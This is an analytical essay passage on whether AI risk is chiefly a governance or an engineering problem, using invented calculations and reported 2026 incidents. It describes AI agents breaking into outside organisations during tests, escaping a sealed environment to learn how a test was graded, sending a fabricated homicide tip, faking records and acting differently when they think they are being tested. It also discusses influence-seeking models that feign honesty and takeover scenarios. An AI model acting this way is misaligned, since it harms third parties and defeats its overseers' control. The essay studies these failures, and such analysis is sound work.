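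Suppose two developers can each spend three months on testing or skip it. The invented numbers are their profits.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A skips testing | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Company A earns more by skipping testing, whether company B tests (14 instead of 10) or skips (7 instead of 4), and the same is true of B. Both therefore skip and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both tested. If skipping carried an expected fine of more than 4, testing would become the better choice for both. The fine requires a regulator that can tell whether a company has tested, but no new engineering.

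Something like this may explain why Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the new version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control.

Competition can also raise standards, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that recruits can see, but it is less likely to work for the monitoring of test logs, which outsiders rarely hear about until something goes wrong.

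AI risk may not remain mainly a governance problem, because future systems may fail even when institutions use the safeguards that would prevent today's failures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he is one of Anthropic's harsher critics because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. A law that requires three more months of testing will achieve little if the available tests can't detect a fault.

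### The same model can be harmless or dangerous

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for relying on ordinary institutions. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Adoption is the slowest, particularly where mistakes can kill. In such fields they expect it to lag decades behind technical progress, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators.

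This gives institutions time and places to intervene. One of the essay's examples is a phishing email, which tricks people into revealing passwords. A model that writes such an email may be unable to distinguish it from ordinary marketing, because the harmful part is the website behind the link. Email scanners and browsers can check the link, so they are a better place for the defence than the model. A hospital can similarly refuse to let a diagnostic system act without a doctor, however capable the system is.

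According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. Governments would still have plenty to do if AI is normal. A legal review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument because most of them happened while developers were training or testing models, before customers had adopted them. Slow adoption limits the harm to people who rely on an AI system, but an agent with an internet connection can affect people who don't, as the Medicare break-in showed.

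Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the organisations under attack should have had better security, and they would be partly right. Claude used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). But on their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which nobody could have fixed in advance.

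### Engineers can't settle whose values a system serves

Engineers could build a recruitment filter that favours applicants who resemble a firm's current staff, or one that searches for people the firm has overlooked. The choice affects who gets a job, so it belongs to employers, legislators and courts. Dafoe's agenda accordingly has a part on what good governance of AI would look like, separate from those on technology and political conflict.

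Some of the risk from more capable AI systems would remain a governance problem even if engineering succeeded completely. Suppose engineers learned to make a model that did exactly what its owner wanted. This would solve the technical problem but make the political one worse, because a company or government with bad intentions would have a model that reliably carried them out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei himself lists AI companies among the risks of AI, partly because they could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

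Yet a society can only choose a system's values if somebody knows how to put them into the system. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but the agents did so anyway. The argument from values proves that governance is necessary, but it gives no reason to think that disputes over values make up most of the risk.

### Resilient institutions can absorb errors

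No policy prevents every accident, and Bommasani and colleagues note that this is true even of perfectly designed safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks", in a passage that Stephens quotes in *AI as Normal Technology*. A resilient society prepares to limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted, instead of relying entirely on preventing one particular disaster.

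Two of the 2026 incidents support them. The Python registry removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, and a spam filter kept the false homicide tip from reaching detectives, though nobody had built either defence with Claude in mind.

Several mediocre defences can work very well together. If three independent checks each miss 10% of failures, only 0.1% of failures get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the checks have the same weakness, they may miss the same failures, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%.

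AI makes shared blind spots more likely. A hospital and its insurer may use the same model, and the regulator may use it to read their reports. METR had this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which copies of that model had taken part. Resilience therefore works best against errors that are small or unrelated. Governance can also help, for instance by requiring important services to use different models, but this only works if the models fail in different ways.

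### Institutions can't correct what they can't see

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could defeat the institutions meant to control it. The first is gradual. Machine learning is good at pursuing easily measured goals, but many important goals are hard to measure. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, while actual crime stayed the same. A company could use it to raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing its regulators.

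At first, people would notice some of these problems and improve the measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and that AI would again pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. An oversight system that waits for incidents would then have nothing definite to react to.

The second failure is more sudden. Developers train a model by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. An influence-seeking model would have a reason to perform well, because developers deploy successful models. If they gave more responsibility to models that seemed honest, seeming honest would become the best way to gain influence. Oversight would work only while the overseers understood more than the system they oversaw. Once people automated the oversight too, the overseeing systems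 could develop the same fault.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seeking models would arise. He sees a reason for hope in that developers change models gradually, so they might shape a model's behaviour well before it was clever enough to pretend. But the general difficulty is real, because developers understand very little of what happens inside their products. Amodei concedes this in his September essay, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

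People control many things they don't fully understand. Regulators have approved medicines based on clinical trials when nobody knew exactly how the drugs worked. A developer can likewise restrict an agent's permissions, keep its logs where it can't alter them and require a person to approve every payment. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly emphasize such methods, which computer security specialists have used for decades.

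The comparison with medicine is limited because a drug can't recognise that it is in a trial and behave better. Anthropic's models formed beliefs about whether their targets were real, and at least one changed its behaviour as a result. Restricting permissions is the stronger part of this reply because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. But it also makes an agent less useful, so companies are tempted to loosen the restrictions.

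#### A calculation with concealed failures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems produce 100 failures in a year. Ninety-five are ordinary faults, and institutions catch and correct 90% of them. In the other five, the system conceals what it did, and institutions catch only 10%.

| | Ordinary failures missed | Concealed failures missed | Total | Concealed share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
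| At the start | 95 × 0.10 = 9.5 | 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 | 14 | 32% |
| Ordinary detection rises to 99% | 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 | 4.5 | about 5.5 | 83% |
| Instead, concealed detection rises to 50% | 9.5 | 5 × 0.50 = 2.5 | 12 | 21% |

Better reporting, more inspectors and prompt corrections could plausibly produce the improvement in the second row, which would prevent more than eight uncorrected failures. A large advance in detecting concealment would prevent two, so governance is clearly the better investment at first. After that improvement, detecting concealment becomes the better investment, because even perfect detection of ordinary failures could prevent only one more uncorrected failure, and 4.5 concealed ones would remain.

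The calculation treats all failures as equally harmful. If a concealed failure did 20 times as much damage as an ordinary one, uncorrected harm would start at 99.5 units (9.5 + 20 × 4.5), and raising detection of ordinary failures to 99% would cut it only to about 91. Concealed failures would cause most of the uncorrected harm once each did a little over twice as much damage as an ordinary one.

The example also assumes that institutions correct every failure they catch, although Robodebt shows that they don't always do so. It assumes too that improving one kind of detection leaves the other unchanged. Better logs would probably expose some concealed failures as well. But a developer that trained a model to stop triggering its monitors might teach it to hide its failures, turning some of the 95 ordinary failures into concealed ones.

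Nobody knows what share of failures is concealed. METR found faked records in about 7% of its transcripts, but they came from one unusual attack, and the figure would not include any concealment that succeeded.

### Some failures may allow no second attempt

The reporting and correction described in earlier chapters require people to survive the first failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that with superintelligent AI they would not. Developers grow a model rather than design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its output is good, so they can't choose what the model ends up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want something that conflicts with human survival and to be able to get it.

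Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work the first time on a much stronger system. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

Small risks add up if society has to take them repeatedly. If each new generation of models had a 2% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one in 20 generations would be about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). Investigating incidents would help only if lessons from milder failures brought the 2% down before an unrecoverable one happened. Christiano adds that if companies became very good at stopping small failures early, the world might never get a medium-sized one alarming enough to produce a serious response.

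Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of this picture. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and they doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that had not proved itself in less important work. There was also at least some warning in 2026, because agents caused alarming incidents before they could do catastrophic damage. Heads of AI companies called for a slower pace within weeks of the Hugging Face investigation.

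There may be little time to act on the warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's infrastructure with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his own estimate of something that has never happened, but anyone who gives it even a small probability has good reason not to rely only on learning from accidents.

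Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that would halt the development of more powerful AI and strictly control the chips needed to train it. They think the underlying problem is technical but that only political action can address it now. People who deny that bad governance causes most of the risk may therefore still depend more than anyone else on governance to reduce it.

### No rule can require a safeguard nobody knows how to build

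A legislature can order companies to install a known safeguard, but if it ordered them to prove that a model would never deceive anyone, they could only fail or pretend to comply. Pretending might be worse, because the public would believe in a protection that didn't exist.

Laws have sometimes pushed companies to develop technology they lacked. In 1970 the US Congress required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars, which carmakers said they could not achieve in time. They obtained several delays, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. A government could similarly set a standard for AI and forbid the release of models that do not meet it.

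Officials could enforce emissions standards for cars because they could measure the exhaust. Bommasani and colleagues point out that there is still no rigorous science of AI evaluation. Without one, a company can optimise its model for the official test and learn nothing about how it will behave elsewhere. A ban on particular models or uses would avoid this difficulty because no one would have to build the missing safeguard. But it would also deprive people of the benefits, and it would work only if outsiders could tell whether companies were obeying it.

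### How governance and engineering depend on each other

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and their colleagues, surveys technical tools that would help people govern AI. Such tools can show where rules are needed, help officials choose between policies and make the rules enforceable. For example, an inspector may need to confirm that the model a company serves to customers is the same one that outsiders tested. A law can easily require the two to match, but somebody has to invent a way to check this without revealing the company's secrets.

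Arms control shows that missing verification tools can limit what a treaty bans. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) applies this to Amodei's proposal to limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. According to the article, the limit would require a way to measure the speed of improvement, which nobody has built.

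The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would partly get around this, because they could check what a satellite can't see, including a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He admits that Anthropic's own safety reports can't do the same job, even at hundreds of pages, because the company decides what to leave out (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

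His main argument is that governance can give engineers more time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can study how that happens. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown delayed the most dangerous capabilities by a year or two and companies used that time to work on alignment.

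Anthropic's draft federal bill relies on both technical evaluation and legal enforcement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who says the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. The department would need an independent evaluator's assessment to support its request. If evaluators couldn't recognise a dangerous model, the court would have no basis for blocking it. Without a court order, a developer could ignore the evaluators.

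A short formula shows what this dependence implies. Let t be the chance that available methods reveal a failure, and g the chance that somebody then orders a correction and enforces it. Both have to succeed, so

chance of correction = t × g.

| Invented case | t | g | Chance of correction | Gain from raising t by 0.1 | Gain from raising g by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recruitment filter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% | 3 points | 9 points |
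| Model that hides its behaviour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% | 9 points | 1 point |

Improving the weaker factor helps most, which means governance for the recruitment filter and engineering for the deceptive model. Whether AI risk is mainly a governance problem therefore depends on the kind of failure. The two factors also affect each other, because officials are less likely to act on doubtful evidence. This is why the single hesitant sentence of legal advice on Robodebt had little effect.

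The obvious objection to Amodei's plan is that more time doesn't guarantee results. Two years will help if alignment research needs about two years, but not if it needs twenty, and a company under pressure might spend the time on new products. Mowshowitz says the plan rests on a theory that careful operations and moderate caution are enough, and he thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei also runs one of the two leading AI companies, and a general slowdown might benefit his company. That is a good reason to let someone else choose the evaluators, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

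### What caused the incidents of 2026

If AI risk is mainly a governance problem, most actual failures should probably come from mistakes that people already knew how to avoid. The table separates mistakes in how people set up or ran the systems from what the models did.

| Incident | Mistake by people | What the model did | Would a known control have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations | Test computers had open internet access, and nobody checked the logs in real time | Attacked real systems, in one case after judging that the target was probably real | Yes, a closed connection |
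| Fourth Anthropic break-in | Staff believed that the tests had no internet access | Entered another organisation's system | Probably the same one |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Staff misjudged earlier alerts, and many tasks were impossible to solve as intended | Escaped a sealed environment and attacked an outside company to learn how the test was graded | Perhaps, if OpenAI had stopped the tests after the alerts |
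| Medicare portal | OpenAI has published little about its setup | Broke in while researching medical spending | Unclear |
| False homicide tip | Instructions didn't forbid submitting forms | Invented a memory and sent it to the police | Yes, a block on submissions |
| Visa applications | The practice form failed to load, and the real one was within reach | Found the real form and submitted it | Yes, the same block |
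| UK AI Security Institute's tests | None known: testers opened the connection and removed some safeguards deliberately | Took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | Possibly the safeguards that the testers had removed |

Counting rows can't show whether human mistakes or the model's behaviour was the main cause. People made a known mistake in five of the seven rows, which seems to support the claim, but the model did something its operators didn't want in all seven. Claude would not have broken into the three organisations if the connection had not been open, or if Claude had stopped to ask whether they were real. Both causes therefore pass the "but for" test that the European Commission proposes for serious incidents.

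At first, Anthropic emphasised the connection. *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, in Financial Express, reports that the company said in July it had found no model "pursuing a goal of its own". Calvin says Anthropic told Congress much the same in a letter and later retreated from that position. Security experts also concluded that companies need better operational controls (Simmons, 2026, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*).

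Operational controls would have been the easiest remedy. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about the open connection until the July review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Trying to load an outside web page from the test computers might have revealed it.

But the three models behaved differently after the same mistake. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real. Opus 4.7 kept going in similar circumstances. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its malicious package, so it tried a free phone number service, tried to pay for a number, and then found an email provider that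 didn't require one. The open connection can't explain these differences. Only six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, but developers run models so often that rare behaviour still occurs.

Bad model behaviour can also begin with an ordinary human mistake. According to Infobae, Amodei attributes Anthropic's incidents partly to broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out. A model may learn to cheat if a faulty training task rewards cheating. Companies could remove many such tasks through careful quality control, using methods they already have. They would still need another way to find out whether the finished model had learned to cheat from the tasks they missed.

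In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. A table that sorts failures into human mistakes and model behaviour has the same limitation. Competition may have led a company to rush its tests, and rushing may have caused both the open connection and the faulty training tasks. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the writer Alberto Romero calls it irrelevant whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from negligence. The difference may not affect how alarmed the public is, but a company that misjudges the cause will fix the wrong problem.

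The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for the governance view. OpenAI had used a known safeguard, a sealed test environment, but its agents escaped. Better management could still have prevented the attack, because the company resumed its tests despite several warnings. But whether a sealed environment is a solved engineering problem evidently depends on how capable the agents inside it are. As agents improve, nobody may know how to prevent some failures that companies can now prevent with routine precautions.

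The table can also include only incidents that somebody noticed. Engineers know how to find the traces of a badly configured connection, but an incident in which a model successfully hid its actions would not appear in the table. The 2026 incidents are therefore good evidence that ordinary mistakes matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence that concealed failures are rare.
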